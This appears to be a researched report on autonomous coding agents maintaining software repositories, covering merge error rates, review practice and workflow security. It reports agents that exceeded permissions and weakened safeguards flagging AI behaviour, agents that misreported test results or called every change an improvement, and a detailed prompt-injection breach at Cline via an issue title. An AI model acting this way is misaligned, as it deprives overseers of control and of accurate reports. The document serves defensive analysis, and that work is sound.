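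The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about any success rate from an AI judge, including OpenAI's. OpenAI reduced the risk of bias by counting only tasks whose actual outcome the classifier could establish. Epoch graded by hand, which is slower but avoids the problem.

Epoch's test also has limits. It covers one organisation's work, much of which isn't programming, and its standard is demanding. Contractor-level work would be good enough for many small code changes.

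### How many faulty changes get merged

Suppose that researchers delegate 100 coding tasks with a 46% success rate, and each task ends in a pull request. If reviewers merge the 46 good pull requests and catch 90% of the 54 failures, they also merge about 5 faulty ones. Roughly one in ten of the about 51 merged changes would then be faulty.

The reviewers in this example do well, and the result is still uncomfortable because they start with more bad changes than good ones. The share of merged changes that are faulty depends on both rates:

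| Agent's success rate | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (OpenAI's estimate for serving code) | 38% | 23% | 3% |
| 35% (4–8 hour tasks in October) | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 46% (2–4 hour tasks in October) | 19% | 11% | 1% |

With a 46% success rate, reviewers would have to catch more than 98% of the failures to reduce the faulty share of accepted work to one in fifty.

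The example is probably too pessimistic about the agents. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that agents finished without intervention, so the other 54% includes some that succeeded after a person stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Some of the actual failures are obvious, such as an agent that gives up or code that doesn't run, and never become a pull request that anyone would consider merging. CI would catch some of the remaining failures.

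After that, the reviewer sees the work that looks right, and catching 90% of the failures in that work is much harder than catching 90% of all failures. If 30 of the 54 failures never became a convincing pull request, and reviewers caught only 70% of the other 24, about 7 faulty changes would get through instead of 5.

A faulty change can also spoil later work that builds on it. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from a collection of AI-generated mathematical results because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. In a research repository, other people's agents may copy a faulty change into new experiments before anyone notices, especially if they collect useful branches as D'Oosterlinck's agent does.

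Reviewing pull requests doesn't cover what an agent does elsewhere. In October, OpenAI reported that internal agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission they hadn't been given, and had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that somebody wanted all 100 changes. That is reasonable at OpenAI, where a researcher delegated each task, but an agent that picks its own tasks from unreviewed discussion will sometimes pick work that nobody wants. If a fifth of its tasks were unwanted and everything else stayed the same, about 9 of the 46 working changes would be unwanted. With the 5 faulty changes, more than a quarter of the merged changes would be broken or unnecessary. Better testing could reduce the number of faulty changes, but it would not catch the unwanted ones because they work.

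## Scheduled agents that maintain repositories for months

The simplest way to keep agents from doing unwanted work is to have someone write the tasks down first. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026), the software developer Dan Holloran describes agents that have maintained eight of his own repositories since the summer. They worked from issues, including features he had filed the night before, so they didn't have to infer what he wanted from a conversation. He reviewed and merged the results himself.

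### Holloran's five runs a day

At 01:05, 06:05, 11:05, 16:05 and 21:05, a Mac mini runs a script that loads credentials, checks usage meters and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a long file of instructions. This first session, the orchestrator, builds a queue of tasks in a fixed order:

1. Repair the main version of any repository where CI is failing.
2. Fix open pull requests that fail CI.
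3. Respond to Holloran's review comments.
4. Work on open issues, starting with the highest priority.
5. Turn follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

The orchestrator runs on Anthropic's Opus model and gives each task to a worker on the smaller Sonnet model. The worker starts from a fresh copy of the repository, makes the change and runs the repository's checks. It then sends the changed lines to a separate Opus session for review, fixes every problem the review finds, and repeats this until the reply is "No issues found". The worker can open a pull request only after that reply.

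The reviewing session never receives the worker's reasoning because, according to Holloran, a model that reviews its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself. In the simplified command he published, the session doesn't receive the issue either. It can spot a bug or a missing test, but it would have trouble telling whether the change resolves the issue, so Holloran checks that himself.

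The workers use a bot account that can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. They ask for Holloran's review only once every check passes. When a decision is his to make, the orchestrator writes the question in a file under a fixed identifier, and a later run can report that it is "blocked on D-Q2". Each pull request also has a comment listing the checks that ran, the number of review rounds, and any criticisms the worker skipped, with its reasons. Holloran reads the skipped criticisms first, which makes sense because those are where the worker overruled its reviewer.

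### What he merged and what went wrong

One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them (92%) within a few hours. By comparison, OpenAI's engineers shipped fewer than 4% of Codex's proposed performance fixes exactly as Codex wrote them. Holloran's agents had an easier job. The repositories include a blog and several small sites, though also three larger web apps with databases, and Holloran both reviews the code and decides what it should do. He picked this run because its volume surprised him, and he doesn't give a total for the five months.

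If "a few hours" means four, he spent at most about seven minutes on each change he merged. That is plenty of time for a routine library update but not much for a new feature. He doesn't report how many of the 33 changes later needed repair.

So far, he has only listed what went wrong, as topics for later posts. Workers reported that tests had passed when CI showed failures. Logins failed without an error, and failed runs returned the exit code for success. Agents sharing one machine interfered with each other. Making some repositories private used up a month's CI allowance in 11 days. He also says he got a "trust boundary" wrong, and mentions strangers' comments on pull requests and access tokens that leaked into transcripts.

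The last item in the queue also weakens the rule that agents work only on what Holloran asked for. An agent suggests an improvement in one pull request, the orchestrator files it as an issue, and a later run can treat it like any other issue. If each merged pull request led to an average of 0.8 more, a single issue from Holloran would eventually produce 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 pull requests, four of them from the agents' own ideas. If the average were one or more, the work could go on indefinitely. Holloran can still refuse each change, but only after the agents have built it. Requiring him to label an agent's issue before a worker can take it would let him refuse the change before it is built.

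### Steinberger's five-minute loop

Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source agent OpenClaw, lets some changes be merged without his involvement. The loop he described in June 2026 wakes Codex every five minutes. Most wake-ups shouldn't start any new work. In Forward Future's *The five-minute repository maintainer loop*, an adaptation of his method, Codex keeps one thread per repository, reads its latest state, and leaves work alone if it is going well. The owner grants separate permissions for sorting issues, writing code, pushing it, repairing CI, merging and releasing, so the agent can check a repository without being allowed to merge anything.

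SkillsMP's *github-project-triage*, a copy of Steinberger's instructions for sorting issues and pull requests, explains how the agent decides what it can handle alone. The copy may differ from the version he used in June. Before it starts work in a local project, the agent checks that it is on the main branch, that the code is up to date, and that there are no unfinished edits. If any check fails, it has to stop and ask him. It also reads the latest comments on each item and treats Steinberger's comments as instructions about what to do next.

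The agent then reads a file called VISION.md, if the repository has one, to judge whether the item suits the product. For each item, it reports the fit, the risk, the evidence, anything blocking the work and the next step. A bug needs a failing test or some other demonstration where feasible, and a feature needs an end-to-end test plan. The agent can't merge a security change based on an explanation alone. It also checks the age of the author's account and their earlier contributions. A good record affects how thoroughly the agent reviews the item, but isn't evidence that the work is correct.

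When Steinberger tells the agent to work autonomously, it goes through the eligible items one at a time until it has landed, closed or deferred each one with evidence. It stops earlier if it needs a decision from him, for example because the product direction is unclear.

VISION.md lets Steinberger approve a direction once instead of approving every task. This works best for requests that plainly contradict the document. But a stranger's feature request can fit the vision and still be something he doesn't want to maintain, or doesn't want this month. Holloran decides on each change, and his bot account can't merge even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Steinberger's limits, as written in this file, depend on the model following them. The file gives no results to compare with Holloran's 33 out of 36.

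### When the agent's notes go stale

An agent that runs for weeks relies increasingly on its own notes about the project. Holloran's orchestrator wrote a note whenever something broke in an interesting way, recording what happened, why, and how to apply the lesson. After five months there were 98 notes, some of which corrected earlier ones. Two rules the agent had learned about CI noise (failures that don't reflect a fault in the code) turned out to be false.

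A false rule of this kind can do a lot of damage. Suppose the agent has noted that the export test fails at random and should be rerun. If the test is catching an occasional fault, the agent will dismiss the warning on every later run, and other changes will come to depend on the faulty code. A true note can also become false. If a colleague moves the export's time limit to another file in October, the agent will follow its August note to the wrong file.

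Jarmak recommends keeping an unaltered record of events and deriving the agent's notes from it, with each note traceable to its source. If the agent rewrites its notes in place, nobody can recover what the rewrite left out. Holloran's format helps because a note that includes the original incident lets him or a later run check the lesson against it.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, tested a more structured way of keeping notes during a task. Their software surrounds Claude Code and has the agent maintain four records:

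- the current problem and the agent's hypothesis about it
- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions
- connections between a change and the code, tests or documents it may affect
- approaches that have repeatedly failed

Fixed rules copy the current problem, recent events and any warnings into a short *working brief*. This avoids errors that a second model could introduce when summarising the history. Before the agent deletes a file or changes how other code calls a function, the software searches for places that the change might affect. The agent inspects them and records what it did about each. If the agent keeps rereading the same file or goes a long time without consulting the brief, a separate session can search the full log for stale assumptions and forgotten findings.

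All three tests used Claude Sonnet 5, with and without StateHarness:

| Test and measure | Claude Code alone | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: individual steps completed | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| RefactorBench: whole chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: related code and documents kept consistent | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench: average score on five tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
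| ChainSWE: issues fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: working behaviour broken (regressions) | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: consistency problems left behind | 60 | 43 |

RefactorBench tests agents on a series of changes to how a repository's code is organised. StateHarness's clearest gain there was in the follow-up work, such as updating documentation and the lines that import code from other files. It may have completed only one more whole chain, because the two percentages would fit five and six chains out of 17.

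Better notes also don't ensure that the agent acts on them. In one task, it recorded that its data compression had missed two targets and that further adjustment might help, but it stopped without trying any.

### Successive fixes to one codebase

ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, comes closest to repository maintenance because it presents chains of related issues from the same project in the order they arose. Zou and colleagues tested an agent on 37 of these chains. The agent works through each chain in one run and submits only the final code, so an early mistake can break a later fix. Even with StateHarness, the agent fixed fewer than two in five issues. Stronger models would probably do better.

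The increase in regressions is a serious drawback for a maintainer. The fix rates are consistent with 40 and 45 repairs out of 114 issues, so StateHarness had about five more repairs and seven more regressions. Whether that is a good trade depends on what broke, but users tend to mind losing a working feature more than waiting for a fix.

A bug in sqlglot, a library that translates between versions of the database language SQL, shows how an agent can cause regressions. Both agents found the same cause and at first made a broad change to shared code. Working without StateHarness, Claude Code stopped once the tests for the reported problem passed, but its change had broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent also reran related tests that had passed earlier, found a new failure, and confined its change to a smaller part of the code. If the benchmark's total counts regressions in the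 same way, this case accounts for ten of Claude Code's 16, so the total could easily be different in another trial.

Adding more supervision by other agents didn't help. Zou and colleagues also tried LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. It fixed 32.5% of the ChainSWE issues and caused 47 regressions, while using about six times as many recorded tokens as StateHarness. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which models read and write.)

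The average ChainSWE run with StateHarness took a little over six minutes, so the test provides little evidence about notes that are months old. It also gives the agent a fixed list of issues, whereas Holloran's agents add to theirs. Zou and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, SlopCodeBench, for evidence that the structure of code degrades as agents repeatedly extend it. Reviewers can easily miss this damage because each pull request can look reasonable by itself.

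### When repetition looks like progress

An agent that works for weeks also has to judge whether it is still making progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that repeatedly edited a sign-up page to get more people to register. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary users would sign up after each change. The agent couldn't see or reach the simulator.

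Park and Choi used the same agent throughout but varied who decided whether to keep each change. In the first arrangement, the agent's claim of improvement was enough to keep a change. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the full page, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject anything without good evidence. In the third, the simulator kept a change only if sign-ups rose. Each arrangement had three trials of six changes, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

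| Who decided | Changes kept, out of 6 | Share of kept changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 2.7 | 0% (by definition) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent said that all 54 of its changes were improvements. In one trial, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, mostly by removing steps and making the page's purpose clear. It then added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial. These are standard advice for such pages, but each one lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. A log of the agent's own descriptions would still show all six changes as improvements.

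The stronger model was more selective, but it also rejected 37.5% of the changes that raised sign-ups. It could read the whole page but could not tell from it how users would respond. On a second task, where the goal was a written list of requirements for the page, the same model did not wrongly reject any changes. The agent's own verdicts remained poor, and half the changes it kept achieved nothing.

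For repository work, this suggests that an AI reviewer can be good at checking a change against a clear specification but bad at judging whether the project needed it. An issue that defines what counts as finished comes close to providing such a specification. Requests like "Improve the export", and much of what an agent might pick up from a chat channel, depend more on judging what the project needs.

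The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and Park and Choi chose which features of the page would attract their imaginary users. They acknowledge these limits and claim only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also changed their main measure. They had planned to count kept changes that had no effect on sign-ups, but there were none, because every unhelpful change that the agent or the stronger model kept had reduced sign-ups. The sign-up page experiment is therefore about mistaking harmful changes for improvements.

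One reported case of actual stagnation comes from a live web service that ran an agent loop for about six weeks. The loop evaluated its own work and counted a new way of analysing the problem as success. It accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The loop detected the stagnation, but counted its analysis of the stagnation as success too. After the operators required results that an outside program could measure, the next cycles shifted from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single uncontrolled case, but a maintenance agent could similarly count tidy-up pull requests as success.

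An outside measure can also mislead. The simulator rewarded the agent for removing the step where users confirm their email address. A real business might well have shared the stronger model's earlier objection that this would only add unverified accounts.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends several safeguards for loops that run unattended: defined end states, a detector for lack of progress, a spending limit, and human approval for anything irreversible. It offers no experiments to support them, but they take little effort to add. The detector is the hardest to build for a repository, because pull requests, closed issues and passing tests can all increase while an agent works through its own suggestions. Holloran could measure progress better by counting only closed issues that he filed himself, and by tracking how often he has to repair or reverse a change he merged.

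## GitHub workflows triggered by public issues: the Cline breach and the separation of reading from writing

Holloran's agents worked from issues that he or the agents themselves had filed. In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, so strangers can join the discussion about the code. An agent that responds to every new issue acts on text that nobody on the team has read, and some of the writers may want to harm the project.

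Attackers mainly use prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, whereas a database can accept commands and data through separate channels. The model has to infer from wording and context which sentences are instructions, so it may carry out an order written in an issue, using whatever tools it has.

### The issue sorter at Cline

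On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, which is open source, added a workflow to GitHub Actions in which Claude analysed each new issue and wrote a first response, to save the maintainers time. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) give accounts of what followed that agree on the main facts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
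| 1 January 2026 | Khan, a security researcher, reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach the company and gets only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in a way that Khan associates with tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
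| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| 17 February | Someone uses a token that still works to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool |

For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, also got OpenClaw, Steinberger's agent, without asking for it. Cline compared the package with the previous release file by file and found no other change except the version number. It also found no unauthorised changes in its source code or its extensions for code editors. The actual harm was therefore small, but Khan had warned that the same flaw could have put malware on millions of developers' machines.

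The evidence that the issue sorter let the attacker in is strong but circumstantial. Cline attributes the breach to the sorter, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to one public issue with an injected instruction in its title. Khan called the sorter the most obvious route but couldn't rule out another, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used it. The suspicious failures began more than a week before Khan published, so his disclosure probably didn't cause the theft.

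### Why read-only access didn't protect Cline

The agent at Cline could read the code on GitHub but not change it, and it could write only to issues. A reviewer who checked only those permissions would probably have approved the workflow.

Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into its prompt. The agent could also run any shell command on the machine where it worked. Khan tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline was using, in a copy of the repository, and it followed his planted instructions every time. Pluto Security's later tests of Claude Tag with a newer model went better, but the security of publishing credentials shouldn't depend on a model refusing such instructions every time.

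The nightly release job held those credentials and the sorting job didn't, but the two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that a repository's workflows reuse to save time. Code running in the sorting job could leave files there that the release job would later load. Cline concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

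Human approval was not a sufficient safeguard either. Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure, but the requirement applied only to Cline's own production workflow. The nightly job's tokens could also publish production releases, so anyone who stole a token could publish without going through the workflow or the maintainer.

Cline might still have prevented the release after 9 February. While replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

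Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and each release carries a record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. Staff who revoke a credential must now test the credential itself. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It admitted that taking 39 days to act on Khan's report was unacceptable and is setting up a formal process for such reports.

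### How a GitHub Agentic Workflow is written

GitHub Agentic Workflows is GitHub's system for running agents in response to issues, schedules and other events. GitHub made it generally available on 28 October 2026, after previews in February and June (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

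A workflow begins as a single text file with two parts. The settings at the top specify what starts the workflow, what the agent may read, which websites it may contact and which changes it may propose. The text below them describes the task in ordinary prose. A command then compiles the file into a standard GitHub Actions workflow.

GitHub's systems enforce the settings, while the prose is only a request to the model to behave in a certain way. According to GitHub, the author has to recompile the file after changing the settings, but an edit to the prose takes effect on the next run without recompiling. A team that reviews only the compiled file could therefore miss a change in what its agent does.

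### One issue, from report to draft pull request

Suppose a stranger reports on a public repository that the data export fails on large files. The team's workflow starts on every new issue and declares that the agent may add up to three labels, post one comment and open one pull request. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes roughly what happens next:

1. GitHub checks whether the stranger may start the workflow. This team has opened it to everyone.
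2. A cleaning step removes hidden control characters, disables mentions so that nobody gets a stray notification, and blanks out links to websites that aren't on the approved list.
3. The agent starts in a sandbox behind a firewall, with read-only access to GitHub. It reads the issue, finds the cause and edits its own copy of the code. When it asks to add a label or open a pull request, the system stores the request in a file and changes nothing on GitHub.
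4. After the agent finishes, a second agent with a security prompt examines the stored requests and the changed lines. It has no write access and gives only a pass or a fail. If it fails them, the workflow stops.
5. Separate jobs carry out the requests that the team declared in advance. The job that adds labels can write to issues, and the job that opens the pull request can write to the code.
6. The pull request appears as a draft, which is the default in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. CI runs, and a person decides whether to merge it.

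If the issue had led the agent to try to close every other issue in the tracker, the attempt would have failed because the team hadn't declared that action. As with Claude Tag, the keys stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't leak them.

The cleaning step does little against prompt injection. It removes text that computers might misinterpret, but a planted instruction in plain English passes through intact. GitHub has a separate filter for that, based on who wrote the text. In public repositories, the agent by default sees only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. A workflow that sorts strangers' issues can't work under that rule, so GitHub tells workflow authors to switch the filter off, even though the agents in these workflows need it most.

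GitHub's design would have made an attack like the one on Cline much harder, mainly because of the sandbox and the firewall, since Cline's agent already had read-only access to the code. A workflow author can still recreate part of the weakness by adding a cache, and GitHub warns against letting protected runs share a cache that untrusted runs can write to.

### What can still go wrong

A permitted pull request can contain a harmful change. Suppose the stranger's issue explains that the export fails behind a company firewall and asks the team to skip the check on the server's security certificate. The agent could make that change and include a passing test. The second agent might catch it, since it looks for changes that introduce vulnerabilities, but by default it runs on the same AI engine as the first and could miss the same problems. An honest user might also make this request, in which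 case there would be no attack to detect, so the reviewer has to know why the check is there.

Reading can also do harm if the agent can publish what it reads. In *GitLost*, Levi reported a test in July in which an agent included private material in a public comment it was allowed to post, because the workflow could read the organisation's other repositories. Limiting the agent to one comment doesn't prevent a leak that fits in one comment. A workflow that responds to the public should have read access only to material the public may see.

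The limits on declared actions apply to each run, and a stranger can start many runs. In an example on GitHub's home page for the system, six runs of an issue sorter cost 257 credits, or about 43 each. At that rate, the default daily budget of 5,000 credits ($50) would allow over 110 runs. If each run opened one draft pull request, somebody could have that many to read in a day. Once the budget is spent, the system skips the agent, so genuine reports have to wait.

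Workflow authors can also bypass the separation by giving the agent direct write access or adding their own jobs. The protections cover neither, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a workflow from the kubestellar project that declares a maximum of three labels but also grants direct write access to issues, which the maximum doesn't constrain. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists merging a pull request as an experimental action that authors can declare, subject to policy checks. A team that declares it may remove the last point at which a person would have read the change.

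For sensitive work, a team can make the workflow pause after the security check until a named reviewer approves the writing jobs. GitHub enforces the pause, and the agent cannot influence it. This protects comments and labels as well as code, but the agent has already done the work by then. To avoid wasting that work, a maintainer can instead read the issue first and start the agent by adding a label, much like the label suggested for the issues that Holloran's agents file. This ensures that someone with authority has at least seen the request, provided no other automation can add the label.

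### Which safeguards teams declare

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) looked for coding agents in the workflows of almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories. It found 15,928 workflow histories with agents in 6,345 repositories. About 8% of repositories less than a year old had used an agent in a workflow, compared with under 3% of older repositories. GitHub Agentic Workflows rose from 0.4% of newly detected workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 27% in the third quarter of 2026.

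The researchers estimated that 38% of the 9,265 agent workflows still in place reviewed code, 34% sorted issues or similar items, and only 6% implemented changes.

Among workflows that start from an issue or a comment, 85% restricted who could start them, but only 19% explicitly specified permissions for the agent's GitHub token. The rest used the repository's or organisation's default, which may be read-only or broad. Missing specifications are therefore a reason to check the default, but they don't prove that the agent has too much access.

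Neither figure measures how many of these workflows are safe. Cline was among the minority that limited their token's permissions, but it let anyone start the agent. Letting only maintainers start the agent also leaves a gap, because a maintainer may call it on an issue that a stranger wrote, and the agent then reads the stranger's text.

The most worrying group is the 327 agent workflows that used GitHub's *pull_request_target* trigger. This trigger can give a workflow access to the repository's secrets while it handles a pull request from an outsider. Only 55% of these workflows restricted who could start them, so almost 150 apparently let any outsider start an agent that could have access to those secrets.

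Ogenrwot and colleagues read the workflow files but didn't observe any runs, and they warn that their measure of who can start a workflow isn't a definitive security assessment. Their detection was more reliable for GitHub Agentic Workflows, where manual checks confirmed 99% of a sample, than for agents called by a typed command, where the figure was 82%.

An estimated 10% of repositories removed all detected agent workflows within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Another 174 removed them on the day they added them. The study doesn't establish why. The agents may have disappointed people, or some teams may have moved the agent to a shared workflow elsewhere, which would look like a removal. Single decisions also affected many repositories at once, as when 32 repositories for packages in the R programming language dropped their agents on 13 September 2026. Because so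 many repositories remove their agents within a year, anyone auditing these agents would need to repeat the audit often.

### How teams write and maintain the instructions

Khelifi and colleagues examined 1,248 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows from 276 repositories. The prose in these files had a median length of 557 words and scored as difficult on a standard readability formula, though the formula also counted code and symbols. The settings took up another 58 lines. Anyone approving such a file has a fair amount to read and has to compare the prose with the settings.

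The researchers labelled the prose instructions in a sample of 288 files. Nearly all described the task and the expected output, but only 27 (9.4%) addressed prompt injection. One of these, from Microsoft's Azure, tells the agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted and never to execute arbitrary instructions from it. Such a sentence may help, but the model could still follow a planted instruction instead. The researchers didn't count protections in the settings, so files that don't mention prompt injection may still have good ones.

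They recommend putting firm limits in the settings and explaining them in the prose. A workflow in Microsoft's ASP.NET Core project includes a prose instruction to post at most one comment and settings that block a second.

Teams keep changing these files. Of 348 files with at least four months between their first and last observed changes, 78% were updated in the fourth month. The rate for all such files is probably lower, because this sample excludes any that people wrote and then forgot. In the median project, 75% of the changes touched the settings and 50% touched the prose instructions, with some touching both. Because the settings determine what the agent can do, a routine-looking edit to them may need closer review than a long rewrite of the instructions.

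Of 365 projects, 108 (30%) used at least one workflow whose source file was in another repository. If that repository's owner changes the file, the project can pick up the new instructions the next time it compiles, and the team may then run a different agent job from the one it approved. Khelifi and colleagues advise treating such files like any other outside software, by pinning the version and reading the changes before updating.

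The repository for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, uses three agents to handle CI failures. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates failures and files issues about them. A second reads those issues and either opens draft pull requests or asks the relevant experts for help. Each day, a third reviews the other two agents' work and the maintainers' reactions to it, then proposes changes to those agents' instructions.

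In one case, maintainers rejected an attempt to modify a cryptography test that applied only to certain platforms. The third agent then proposed a rule to send such failures to the people responsible for that area. Its automated push failed, so the system saved the proposal as an issue, and a reviewed pull request added the rule in July. The rule now guides what the agents attempt.

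## Agents' pull requests in public repositories: acceptance, quality and review

Claude Tag, Kolega and GitHub Agentic Workflows normally leave the final decision on a pull request to its reviewer. Companies publish little about how well their reviewers make these decisions. Public repositories are easier to study because GitHub publicly records when an agent opened each pull request, who commented on it and whether anyone merged it.

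Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests by Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A developer usually launched the agent, so the collection is better evidence of how people review work they asked for than of how they review work an agent started unprompted.

### How much depends on the repository

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much the outcome of an agent's pull request depends on the repository that receives it. The data cover 33,596 pull requests that agents opened over about seven months, from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025. They come from 2,807 repositories, each with over 100 GitHub stars. The main analysis keeps the 392 repositories with at least ten agent pull requests and complete records. Its main measure is the time from when a pull request is opened until a person or an automated rule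 merges or closes it.

Waits vary both between repositories and within each one, and Russo separates the two with a multilevel model. In Russo's example, one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another resolves three after 20, 40 and 80 hours. The longest wait in each repository is four times the shortest, but the typical wait is twenty times longer in the second, so most of the variation lies between the repositories. The model expresses this as a share:

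share between repositories = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between repositories and σ² is the variance among pull requests in the same repository. Russo calculates both on a logarithmic scale so that a few very long waits don't dominate the results.

For agents' pull requests, the share of variation that lay between repositories was 0.50 before any adjustment. After Russo accounted for the size of the change, the type of task, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, size and age, among other things, the share of the remaining variation that lay between repositories was 0.39. Without one unusual repository, it would be 0.31.

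Repositories also differ in how they treat people's pull requests, but less than in how they treat agents'. In 280 repositories with enough of both kinds, the variance between repositories was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, a ratio of 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits run to several hours, an agent's pull request waits about 2.8 times as long as usual in a repository one standard deviation slower than average, and a person's waits about 2.2 times as long. Rejections followed the same pattern. The cause is unclear, and part of the difference may arise before review starts, because the size of pull requests shows a similar gap between agents and people.

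Written policies were too rare to explain any of this. Russo looked for rules on whether contributors may use agents, whether they must disclose it, and what a human has to do. Only 7 of 316 repositories had such a policy in force when an agent opened a pull request there, while 169, more than half, had a file such as AGENTS.md with instructions for agents on how to work on the code. Seven repositories are too few to show whether policies help, and some maintainers probably apply unwritten rules.

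### Why pooled acceptance rates mislead

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 71.48% across the same 33,596 pull requests. Codex opened 21,799 of them, so nearly two thirds of the evidence concerns one agent and the projects whose developers chose it. Calculating a separate rate for each agent doesn't fully separate the agent's effect from the repository's, because 285 of Russo's 392 repositories received pull requests from only one agent.

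Acceptance rates can vary greatly between repositories. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while repositories that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Suppose two equally good agents each send 100 fixes. The first sends 80 to repositories in the high-acceptance group and 20 to those in the low-acceptance group, so about 74 are accepted. The second does the reverse, and about 43 are accepted. Their pooled acceptance rates would differ by 31 points even though they perform identically in any given repository.

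A high merge rate can also mean that pull requests received little review. In the group of repositories with the highest acceptance rate, developers accepted 96% of Codex's performance fixes, and 97% of the merged fixes had no third-party review. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, so many of these merges may only show that developers were satisfied with their own agents' work.

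Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand and found a clear failure by the agent in 36%. Another 31% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as being duplicates or being overtaken by other changes. The remaining 33% had no visible explanation, often because someone closed the pull request without a comment. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found seven reasons for rejection that applied only to agents' pull requests. One was that the agent couldn't reach information it needed, for example because the information was in another repository. An agent that reads a team's chat but not its meeting notes has a similar problem.

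Other recent figures vary with what the researchers counted. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 46% of agents' fixes were rejected. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divided the projects' development into four quarters and found that the acceptance rate peaked at 68.2% in the third rather than rising steadily. Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), made the most informative comparison. They found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than pull requests the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. Comparing within projects removes most of the differences between repositories, but developers may well give agents different tasks from the ones they keep.

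### How fast agents' changes go in, and what happens to them later

In Russo's data, 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In the comparison with people, 9.6% of the agents' resolved pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, versus 2.9% of the human ones.

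Merging a pull request in two minutes leaves colleagues almost no time to object, but it isn't necessarily careless. Owners or members of the repository launched 44% of the agent pull requests, and they may have read the code on their own machines before opening them.

These figures come from 2025, and review habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed repositories over a longer period. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14%, the usual rate for human pull requests, by early 2026. Older claims that most agent code is merged unread are therefore a poor guide to current practice.

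The independence of the reviews is less clear. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. People could be reviewing more of the pull requests but looking less closely at each.

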